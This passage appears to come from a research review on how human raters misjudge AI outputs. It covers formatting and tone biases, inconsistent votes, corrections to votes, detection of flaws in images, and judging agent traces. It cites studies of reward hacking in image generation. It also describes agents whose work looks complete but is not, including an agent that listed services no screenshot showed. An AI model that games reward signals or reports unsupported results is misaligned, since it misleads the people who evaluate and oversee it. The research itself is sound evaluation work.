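Bold text also predicted votes less strongly in longer conversations. In the full model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when the visitor voted after one question, and 3.1% higher odds when the visitor had asked more. This may be because visitors rely on visible structure until they have better evidence. But visitors chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the start from those who stopped after one question.

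*Style over Substance* (2026) examined people's preferences between AI-written descriptions of emotions. A simple program given only the lengths of the two descriptions and which models wrote them predicted these preferences about as well as AI judges with seven billion parameters. An AI judge could therefore match people's votes without having learned to assess content. People may still have considered the content, because some models may write better descriptions than others.

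### Taste or belief

Raters may prefer confident or well-formatted answers because they like the style or because they take it as a sign of correctness, and votes alone don't distinguish the two. Suppose one rater values confident prose for its own sake at 0.5 units. Another rater doesn't care about tone and values a correct answer 5 units more than an incorrect one. A confident tone raises this rater's estimate of the chance that an answer is correct from 70% to 80%, which is also worth 0.5 units. Under the standard choice rule with β = 1, both raters pick the confident version of the same answer 62% of the time.

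For the first rater, the 0.5 units are part of G, the value of the outcome, and a model that learns to sound confident gives this rater something they want. For the second rater, the units are part of b, the amount by which the answer looks better than it is, unless confident answers are correct more often. If a model learns to sound confident about everything, the second rater gets no more correct answers than before.

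Formatting could also improve the rater's picture. Raters skip much of what they are shown, and bold text may direct them to the parts that matter. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. But such signals could also direct raters away from a mistake.

To separate raters' taste from their beliefs, researchers need to vary the style of the answers and ask raters both which answer they like and what they think is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now long out of date, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B.

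The study first tested which faults lower an answer's score. One group of people marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, and a different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had supplied lowered it much less. The scorers may not have minded these errors much, or may not have noticed them.

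In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Other instructions asked for complex or simple language. Separate groups of raters scored quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, because the instructions might have changed how many errors the answers really contained.

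Raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers by the researchers' own count, apparently because they were shorter and stated fewer facts, yet raters marked more errors in them. Tone therefore changed what raters believed about the content.

One weakness of the experiment is that the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. Another is that the standard of truth was the researchers' own checking. Raters may also mark errors in an answer because they already dislike it. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed people answers written for a different question. Raters correctly called these irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the question. Caution may have had a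 similar effect by making a poor first impression that affected raters' other judgments, but the error marks misrepresent the answer whether or not this happened.

The link to votes is also indirect. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but better answers may also sound more assertive. Different people marked errors and scored quality, so the results don't show how much of the preference for assertive answers comes from missed errors.

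Later work supports the general finding with other cues. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a comment's source biased judgements of how logical it was, more in people than in language models. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had online workers check whether people's statements were true. The workers generally overestimated truthfulness, especially when they liked the speaker, and those who were confident in their judgement tended to be less accurate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people through several rounds of evaluating AI answers and reported that they relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. They sometimes rewarded the fluency and apparent completeness that hid errors.

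The decisive experiment on formatting would keep every word the same and randomly add or remove bold text and headings. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026. If raters also marked errors, it could show whether formatting changes their beliefs or only their enjoyment.

### When the same rater judges again

Both explanations assume that the rater has a preference to express, which can be tested by asking again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly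 better".

The standard choice rule predicts something like this apparent unreliability. A rater who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. This calculation ignores ties, which the study allowed. Stronger preferences were also more stable, as the rule implies. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but their behaviour is consistent with a real preference combined with random noise.

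People's ratings can be much more stable when the question is descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. Different people agreed much more about similarity of form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) than about similarity of meaning (0.33). If votes work the same way, formatting may predict them partly because raters perceive it more uniformly than they perceive meaning.

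Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many votes express a preference, and they looked for inconsistency in two existing collections. They sort responses into four categories. Non-attitudes have no preference behind them, and constructed preferences are formed on the spot. Measurement artifacts come from a failure of the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the answer. The fourth category is genuine preferences, which may not be fully settled.

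PRISM contains 44 cases in which someone scored exactly the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a greeting and its polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Researchers who examined these cases classified this one as a non-attitude, since it is hard to see what preference could produce those scores. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A third person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words, which suggests that the person didn't read it the first time. In the researchers' terms, that would be a measurement artifact, and possibly also a constructive error.

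The researchers classified 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as artifacts. These percentages do not apply to ratings as a whole. The researchers inferred each cause from the content and the scores, which can fit more than one explanation. For example, a person who scored a greeting at 10 might have been annoyed with the conversation or slipped with the slider.

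The other collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, the same person rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

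They then removed the least consistent raters, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their summary, they write that this also moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. But in their detailed results, 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of raters, with the more consistent half seeing more harm. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

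Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because it is associated with more lenient judgements. But the scale could produce some of this pattern. A person who rates nearly every request above 90 has no room for ratings that differ by 15 points, so strict raters may look consistent only because their scores are near the top. Filtering therefore changes the verdicts but does not necessarily make them more accurate.

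The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering by consistency produces better reward models, or established how common the problem is or how much it affects trained models. They also acknowledge that consistency tests miss some failures. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. Inattention might explain part of the inconsistency, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persists among people who pass attention checks.

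A defender of the standard view can reply that preferences don't have to be fixed to be useful. On a random-utility account, a person's valuation varies between occasions, and how often they choose each option shows how strong their preference is on average. Someone who picks A over B on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can usefully learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that reflect legitimate considerations. They object that the account can't distinguish such preferences from non-attitudes, or from variation caused by wording and presentation order.

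The objection is stronger for presentation effects than for non-attitudes. If raters have no preference and choose at random, they pick each answer half the time, and the reward model correctly learns to score the two equally. These votes waste money but do little harm. But if raters with no preference tend to pick the answer with more bold text, the reward model learns to reward bold text.

### What more raters can fix

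Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of picking the worse of two answers, and their mistakes are independent. If five raters judge the pair and the majority decides, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are. The probability is

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 16%

Suppose instead that all raters choose the worse answer in 30% of pairs, perhaps because it sounds more authoritative, and always choose the better answer in the rest. A single rater is still wrong 30% of the time, but so is a majority of any size. In an intermediate case, all raters might choose the worse answer in 10% of pairs and make independent mistakes 22% of the time on the others. A single rater would again be wrong about 30% of the time.

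| Number of raters | All mistakes independent | 10% of pairs mislead everyone | 30% of pairs mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 11% | 30% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% | 30% |

With five raters per pair, the first two cases look almost the same. A developer could see errors fall from 30% to 17%, conclude that mistakes average out, and pay for many more votes, even though extra votes can never bring the error rate below 10%.

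Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' shared errors could come from their working conditions as well as from the answers they compare. Rating companies may move the same workers between comparing answers and labelling violent or distressing material. If the strain makes them favour certain replies, such as ones that offer immediate and intense emotional validation, many raters could shift in the same direction. The paper sets out predictions and a plan for testing them but has no data. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, so there is little evidence that it affects preference votes.

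### Correcting votes after the fact

If collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias, a developer can try to adjust the votes already collected. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the effect of length or formatting, but this also removes whatever quality goes with them. A developer can also overrule particular votes. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs that most strongly showed voters rejecting a refusal in favour of unsafe content, and swapped the winner and loser. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer. The voters probably saw the unsafe answer correctly and wanted it, so the swap overrode their preference and had little to do with mistaken beliefs.

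Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, aim at mistakes in judgement. They give each comparison its own β, where researchers usually fix one value for all of them. A language model acting as a judge looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

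β = sigmoid(k(θ − D))

θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. The reward model then learns much more from the first choice than from the second.

Horter and colleagues tested this mainly on about 29,000 questions that tempt people into known errors. In a classic example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers paired an unbiased answer to each question with a biased one, and simulated raters who often chose the biased one. They then trained models on these choices and measured how often the models gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

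| Biased votes for each unbiased vote | β fixed at 1 | β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the same model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. With three biased votes for every unbiased one, ordinary training almost eliminated unbiased answers, while training with a varying β raised their share above 42.4%.

Lowering β can reverse a three-to-one majority, even though β is supposed to measure noise, because D depends on which answer the rater chose. The method in effect lets the judge decide which votes count. For the illustrative values above, three biased votes at a β of 0.05 initially pull the reward model one way with a combined weight of 0.15, while one unbiased vote pulls it the other way with a weight of 0.95.

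Most of the information about which answer is right must therefore come from the judge. The trained model's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four on which the judge did little better than guess. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the types that it consistently got backwards.

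Real preference data would be harder than the simulated data, in which raters made textbook errors and each question had a known unbiased answer. When a rater has skipped a false sentence near the end of a long answer, the judge has to notice that the sentence is false, and a judge that is itself biased toward a confident tone may miss it. Varying β also discards most of the information in a mistaken vote, whereas the belief-aware learner is designed to keep it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret what people say they want risks paternalism. If the judge mistakes an unusual but genuine preference for a bias, that preference will have little effect on training.

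## Experiments on judging AI-generated images

Image raters usually decide within seconds, often without instructions to check for flaws. The largest experiments on what people miss in AI-generated images asked participants to tell these images from photographs. Preference raters do a different task, but the results are still the best measure of what people see in a short look.

### How people choose between images

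Pick-a-Pic is a public collection of image preferences from a website where people make images for themselves. According to *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), a user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The site then replaces the rejected image and the user chooses again. Other developers recruit raters to judge images that the raters didn't request. For part of the data behind *HPSv3* (2025), 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and the researchers trained their reward model only on pairs where raters agreed strongly. This removes noise but keeps any mistake that nearly all raters make.

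*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) reports on over 2 million votes that the company Rapidata collected through mobile apps. A session of up to three image pairs took only 12.5 seconds on average, or about four seconds per pair if a rater judged all three. Raters who were asked which image they preferred didn't see the prompt, so they couldn't know whether an image was missing something from it.

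Even raters who see the prompt may be told to overlook small departures from it. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) instructed raters to choose the more attractive image if the other matched the prompt only slightly better. A rater could therefore notice that the more attractive image shows a table set for five when the prompt specified six, and still be correct to choose it.

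In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between two images, with the prompt on the screen and no time limit. People took 11 seconds per choice on average, but spent only 2.3 seconds looking at the image they chose and 2.1 looking at the other. They presumably spent much of the remaining time reading the prompt. About a second before they chose, their gaze began to shift toward the image they would pick. The researchers had excluded pairs with severe flaws and did not analyse which parts of an image people looked at, so we can't tell whether anyone looked at a flaw and accepted it.

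Two seconds may be a normal time to look at an image, even for someone with a question to answer. In *HumanVQA* (2026), people who could view images for as long as they liked looked for a median of 1.8 to 2.7 seconds.

### What a longer look reveals

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested how much looking longer helps people tell AI-generated images from photographs. Visitors to a public website judged whether images of people were real or AI-generated. The main phase used 149 photographs and 450 images made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers had picked these 450 from over 3,000, leaving out those that looked fake at first glance. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly limited each viewing to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit.

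With one second to look, people correctly classified 72% of both the AI images and the photographs. With five seconds, both figures rose to 77%. Accuracy on photographs then levelled off, while accuracy on AI images reached 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. The share of AI images on which people did no better than guessing fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds, and unlimited time did not reduce it further. For one image, accuracy rose from 27% at one second to 70% at 20 seconds.

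Kamali and colleagues also sorted the flaws into types. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and overlong necks. Stylistic flaws include waxy skin and a cinematic look. Functional flaws are things that couldn't work or make no sense, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, or garbled text on a shirt. (Violations of physics, such as shadows pointing different ways, and breaches of social norms were too rare to compare.) These are the results for the harder images, which people identified less than 80% of the time:

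| Type of flaw in the image | Accuracy at 1 second | Accuracy at 5 seconds | Improvement from 1 second to unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 18% |
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 11% |

Longer viewing helped people most with functional flaws. Kamali and colleagues explain that these flaws are often outside the main subject, and that spotting them takes some familiarity with the object. In one image, a tennis racket was lopsided and its strings were loose, but nothing was obviously wrong with the person holding it. When people explained their answers, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional flaws, although the researchers found functional flaws in 59% of the harder images and anatomical flaws in 51%.

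These figures give some support to quick voting. Guessing would be right half the time, so people who reached 72% in one second already had about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing that they had after 20 seconds. But some of the correct answers were lucky. Suppose people notice something wrong in a share p of AI images, and call the rest AI as often as they wrongly call a photograph AI, which was 28% of the time at one second. Then

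p + (1 − p) × 0.28 = 0.72

and p is about 61%. The same calculation for 20 seconds gives about 77%. On this rough estimate, people miss the signs in 39% of AI images after a one-second look and in 23% after a 20-second look.

If raters missed flaws in preference pairs at these rates, a developer who assumed they always saw the flaws would underestimate how much the flaws matter. Suppose again that two outputs differ only in a flaw worth 2 units, and that raters choose at random when they miss it. The developer would estimate the flaw at 1 unit from votes cast after one second of viewing and at 1.3 units from votes cast after 20 seconds, so longer viewing would correct only about a third of the error.

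The true miss rates for preference raters could be higher or lower. Kamali and colleagues chose convincing images, which were harder to identify than 84% of the images they later generated from the same prompts without selection. Raters judging unselected images would probably notice more. But the visitors knew they were looking for fakes, and at the start of the experiment they called 63% of images AI-generated. Someone asked which of two images is nicer has no such reason to be suspicious. In the experiments on unexpected events, people often missed things in plain view when their task directed their attention elsewhere, which suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

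### Why the studies disagree

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found that its 165 users were right only 53.8% of the time about whether an image was AI-generated, although they took an average of 7.3 seconds per image.

One difference between the studies is how they chose their images. Pavão used captions of real photographs of a man or a woman as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each several times, and picked the most realistic results. Kamali and colleagues used older generators and also included groups of people, which give a generator more chances to make a mistake. But their visitors still identified 73% of AI portraits, so the type of scene explains little of the gap. Both studies selected their images by hand, but one may have been stricter than the other. Selection can make a large difference. For the most convincing images in a sample from Kamali's study,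 accuracy was 31 percentage points lower on the hand-picked version than on new images from the same prompt.

The studies also handled viewing time differently. Pavão's participants chose how long to look. Slower answers were more often correct, but this doesn't show that looking longer improves accuracy, because careful people may both take longer and do better. Kamali and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning viewing times at random.

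People can still identify many portraits from newer generators. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both current in July 2025, and found an average accuracy of 85.2%. The mix of images may account for part of this high score. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-generated, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Participants also often said they relied on skin texture or a painting-like look. A recognisable style can reveal that an image is AI-generated even when nothing in it is wrong.

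Recognising that an image is fake is therefore different from noticing its flaws. A person might recognise the glossy style of an AI image and never see that a hand has six fingers. People can also see flaws that aren't there. In *Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024), 200 people judged images and marked any area that had influenced them. When they correctly accepted a photograph as real, they relied on their general impression 71% of the time. When they wrongly called a photograph AI-generated, they pointed to a specific area 63% of the time. Looking for flaws had led them to find something suspicious in a genuine photograph. A developer who tells preference raters to look for mistakes should expect them to report some that don't exist.

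### Preferring an image and checking it

Researchers could test quick preferences directly by showing raters the same pairs of images briefly and then at length, and counting how many votes change. The closest published comparison seems to be the Rapidata study, which varied the question instead of the viewing time. Some raters chose the image they preferred, while others saw the same pairs and chose the more plausible image, the one with "fewer odd or impossible-looking things".

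Stable Diffusion ranked last of four models on preference but second on plausibility, while DALL-E 3 ranked second on preference and last on plausibility. The change was small. Based on the published scores, Stable Diffusion would win 48% of preference votes against DALL-E 3 and 51% of plausibility votes. Both groups of raters were also in a hurry. The comparison shows that preference and plausibility votes measure different things, but it doesn't show whether the people voting on preference missed the impossible objects or saw them and didn't care.

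*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) comes closer to separating these explanations. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images overall and on six specific qualities, including aesthetics, anatomy and whether the image contained the requested objects. Overall preference followed aesthetics closely and correlated strongly with every quality except the requested objects. The raters had to consider the objects for each pair, so they probably didn't forget to check. They may have cared little about a missing object, or the two images in most pairs may have differed too little in this respect for it to matter. The strong correlations for the other qualities are also ambiguous, because a rater who likes an image may judge its anatomy generously.

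Other studies test what reward models learn from quick votes. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had people rate the plausibility of images from Pick-a-Pic. Only about 10% of the images were free of visible flaws. Scores from PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic votes, had almost no correlation with these ratings (0.01). *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested HPS, another reward model trained on human preferences, on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one flawed one. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 53% of the pairs.

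These reward models might be bad at detecting flaws, whatever the voters noticed. PickScore is built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When Liang and colleagues trained CLIP directly on plausibility ratings, the correlation reached 0.39. That is far from perfect, but it suggests that PickScore does poorly mainly because the votes contained little information about plausibility. In a collection where nine images in ten have flaws, many votes must have been between two flawed images, which would make it harder for a model to learn that flaws matter even if every voter saw them.

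### Asking raters to mark what is wrong

Liang and colleagues designed feedback that records more than a choice between images. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, covers about 18,000 images, each judged by three people. The raters read the prompt, examined the image, and clicked on spots that were implausible or didn't match the prompt. They also selected the words of the prompt that the image had left out or got wrong, and scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. If the prompt asked for a table with six places and the image showed five, a rater could select the word "six" and still give the image a 5 for aesthetics.

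The researchers combined the marks on each image into a map of where raters saw problems, and trained a model to predict both the maps and the scores. Its predictions of plausibility correlated with people's ratings at 0.69. *ImageDoctor* (2025), a later model trained on the same data, raised the average correlation across the four scores from 0.59 to 0.74.

The form of the question also affects how well raters agree. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had the same six people judge images in several ways. These are their results, using Krippendorff's alpha:

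| What people judged | Form of the question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Visible flaws | Paint over the flawed areas | 0.82 |
| Text in the image | Correct or not | 0.63 |
| Text in the image | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.81 |
| Text in the image | Check each word | 0.89 |

Some disagreement came from people's lack of knowledge. When asked whether an image showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named subject, people answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference images beside the question cut this to 2.5%.

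Higher agreement doesn't prove that raters found more of the flaws, since all six could overlook the same loose racket string. The painting task also removes differences in how harshly raters score a flaw, without improving anyone's perception. Two people who see the same bent finger may give the image a 2 and a 4. If both paint over the finger, they agree, but a developer still doesn't know how much the flaw matters to them.

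People miss many flaws in AI-generated images even when they know what to look for. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people to check 600 images for flawed hands. By majority vote, they flagged 62% of the images that existing datasets labelled as flawed, and 81% of the images they flagged had that label. They disagreed most about hands that were small, blurred or partly hidden, and about crowded scenes and artistic styles. The dataset labels also came from people, so some of the apparent misses may reflect different standards. But if people miss up to 38% of flawed images when asked directly about hands, people comparing whole images are unlikely to notice nearly every flaw.

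*ArtifactLens* is mainly about detecting flaws automatically. Burgess and colleagues gave existing vision-language models (AI models that take both images and text) close-up crops, labelled examples and better instructions, without retraining them. On a scale that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.56 to 0.82 at finding flaws in people. With a total of only 400 labelled examples, it reached 0.74. Before these changes, the models missed most flaws because they seldom called anything flawed, and telling them to report a flaw even when they weren't sure helped. The models already had much of the necessary ability, and the same may be true of raters who see a flaw only when someone asks about it.

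Flaws in objects remained difficult to detect automatically. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.40 on misshapen objects, and *MagicMirror* (2025) found that its detector caught flaws in human and animal anatomy better than flaws in the shapes of objects or how they interact. These resemble the functional flaws that people take longest to notice, so an automatic check may be weakest where a hurried rater most needs help.

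Marking takes more effort than choosing, but a yes-or-no check can give stable answers. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), people judged whether images were correct for their prompts, and 150 of 153 repeat labels matched the earlier ones. *CSFlow* (2026) combines checking with choosing. Participants first rejected images with visible faults, and only pairs in which both images passed went to a vote on quality, realism and aesthetics. This prevents voters from rewarding flaws caught in the check, but they can still reward flaws that everybody missed.

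### Whose look counts

A defender of quick votes can object that all of this judges an image as if it were a report, when people often want an image for the impression it makes. If a thousand people enjoy a poster and none of them notices the extra finger, it is hard to say how the finger harmed anyone. For such images, the viewer's impression is part of the outcome, and a rater's first reaction is a sample of that impression. *PrefGen* (2025) takes this view of online raters who judge quickly by colour and style, calling their reactions "a more realistic proxy for general user behavior" than those of experts.

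This is a good argument for images meant only to be looked at. It doesn't cover an assembly diagram, a shop sign, or a caterer's table plan, because people will act on what these show. It also doesn't cover a user who asked for six places because there are six people in the family. That user wants six places in the image, even if someone else wouldn't count them.

Even for a purely decorative image, the argument supports quick votes only if raters look in the same way as the eventual viewers. Suppose one image has more striking colours than another, worth 1 unit to everyone, but also has a flaw that costs 1.5 units to anyone who notices it. If a share q of viewers notice, its average advantage is

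1 − 1.5q

The striking image is the better one if fewer than two-thirds of viewers notice its flaw. Estimates from Kamali's experiment suggest that 61% would notice it in one second and 77% in 20 seconds, so the image wins among people scrolling past but loses among people who stop to look. Both groups judge their own experience correctly, but a developer makes an error by using the first group's votes to train a generator for the second.

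The screen people use may also affect their accuracy. In Kim and Kim's study, people on computers were 3.7 percentage points more accurate than people on phones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Votes collected on phones may be a good guide to images that people will see on phones, but not to images they will print.

Pick-a-Pic avoids part of the problem because its voters wrote the prompts and may go on to use the images. But they vote just after seeing the images for the first time. Someone who hangs an image on the wall will look at it many more times and may later notice a flaw, such as a sixth finger. Developers could test how much this matters by asking people to judge the images again after using the one they picked. If most still preferred it, a quick vote would be good enough for that use, even if the voters had missed some flaws.

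## Studies of people judging what an agent did

A rater can see a whole image at once and recheck any detail, but an agent's work is spread over dozens or hundreds of actions, some of which change things that never appear on a screen. Raters judge this work from a trace, which is a record of what the agent did, such as a series of screenshots, a list of actions or a written summary. They may misjudge the work because they misread the trace or because the trace misrepresents what the agent did.

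### Why an agent's work is hard to judge

Mistakes are easier to miss in long trajectories. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on recordings of people doing computer tasks, with a median length of 121 steps. It created mismatches by swapping the instructions of two similar tasks. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. The person then recolours and exports the logo as instructed, so the work looks complete to anyone who doesn't check the shape. An AI judge given no instruction called almost every recording a success, whether or not its instruction had been swapped. A judge that saw the instruction but only the last screenshot did no better than guessing.

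People also find such recordings hard to check. The company that supplied the reviewers said each recording took about three hours to review. The researchers still couldn't resolve doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings, so they didn't use them as examples of success, even though the people in them had been trying to follow the instructions.

The trace also may not show whether the agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had graduate students judge 931 attempts by phone agents from screenshots, actions and the agents' written reasoning. For 205 of these, a program also checked the state of the phone. The published percentages imply that the students called 78 of the 205 attempts successful, and that the program marked 10 of those 78 as failures. The program passed only one of the 127 attempts that the students called failures,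 so the students were more generous in 10 of the 11 disagreements. The program's check may have been too strict in some of those ten, and the paper doesn't report who was right. Most of the paper's AI judges were also too harsh on some of the same attempts, rejecting successes because nothing on the screen showed the change.

### Process and outcome

A rater can judge how well an agent went about a task, or whether the user got what they wanted. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask for these judgements separately. Suppose an agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login to add anything to the basket. The agent gets full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the product isn't in the basket.

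Their outcome question is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. To answer it, raters need a standard for what counts as done as well as a correct picture of what happened. Under their guidelines, a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 but not for buying a warranty that nobody requested.

A single vote on an agent's work combines a judgement of the process with a judgement of the outcome. Raters can use the first in place of the second, because a sensible-looking process is evidence of a good outcome. This evidence is weakest when the agent does nearly everything right and then fails at the last step.

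### Judging the same work twice

Rosset and colleagues built an automatic verifier, a system of AI prompts that scores an agent's work against a list of criteria and looks for the screenshots relevant to each one. To test it, they assembled a dataset, CUAVerifierBench. One part contains 106 attempts at web tasks by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. At least two outside raters judged each attempt, after practising on ten others. They first saw the task, the criteria and the trajectory without the verifier's scores, then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

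After seeing the verifier's output, raters changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements. Of the 34 changes, 31 went from success to failure in agreement with the verifier, and two went from failure to success in agreement with it. Only one went against it. The published error rates make it possible to work out what this did to the final labels, which combine the raters' judgements of each attempt:

| | Before raters saw the verdict | After |
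|---|---|---|
| Attempts labelled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, attempts the verifier had rejected | 18 | 6 |
| Agreement between two raters on the outcome | 79.6% | 82.5% |

So a second look with the verifier's help removed 12 of the 29 apparent successes, or about 41%.

One explanation is that raters had missed evidence and the verifier's output showed it to them. Rosset and colleagues quote a rater who describes several such cases. In one, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent set the right filters, which made the rater trust the result, but a cheaper car was still visible in the list. In another, the agent found the neighbourhood maps the user had asked for but never passed on the list. In a third, it named some parcel shops and listed services that no screenshot showed. The rater had accepted these because they sounded normal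 for such shops, and admitted to "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge". This constructive error resembles the event completion found in laboratory experiments with films.

The other explanation is that raters deferred to the verifier. They saw a confident, detailed verdict and had to say whether they agreed with it, which makes agreeing easy. The direction of the changes doesn't help to decide between the explanations. The verifier had rejected 18 attempts that raters initially accepted and accepted only four that they initially rejected, so raters who simply gave in would also have moved mostly from success to failure. Some may have given up a correct judgement, because the verifier can be too strict. In a separate set of 140 attempts, it rejected about a third of those that Microsoft's own experts had independently called successful.

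Complete deference doesn't fit the results either. Raters kept six of the 18 successes that the verifier had rejected. If they had all adopted its verdicts, they would also have agreed with one another almost every time, but their agreement rose by only three percentage points. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, even fell from 0.57 to 0.53. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

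Chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%, because two people who both answer "failure" most of the time will often match by luck. Observed agreement rose too little to offset this.

The rater's examples show that at least some of the 31 changes corrected real mistakes, since anyone can check whether a cheaper car is on the screen, but they don't show how many did. To find out, an experiment could give raters some verdicts that wrongly report a failure. If raters changed their minds about as often for false reports as for true ones, deference would be the better explanation. Showing raters the relevant screenshot without a verdict would test whether they were correcting real mistakes.

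The answer also affects how good the verifier appears. Its kappa with the raters' labels was 0.39 before the raters saw its output and 0.63 afterwards, and Rosset and colleagues use the later labels to compare it with rival verifiers. But it scored 0.64 against the independent expert labels, so its good performance doesn't depend only on raters who had seen its verdicts.

### When experts agree on a success

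Rosset and colleagues also rechecked part of AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent trajectories labeled by experts. One of their own experts examined 30 trajectories that the original experts had called successful and judged eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

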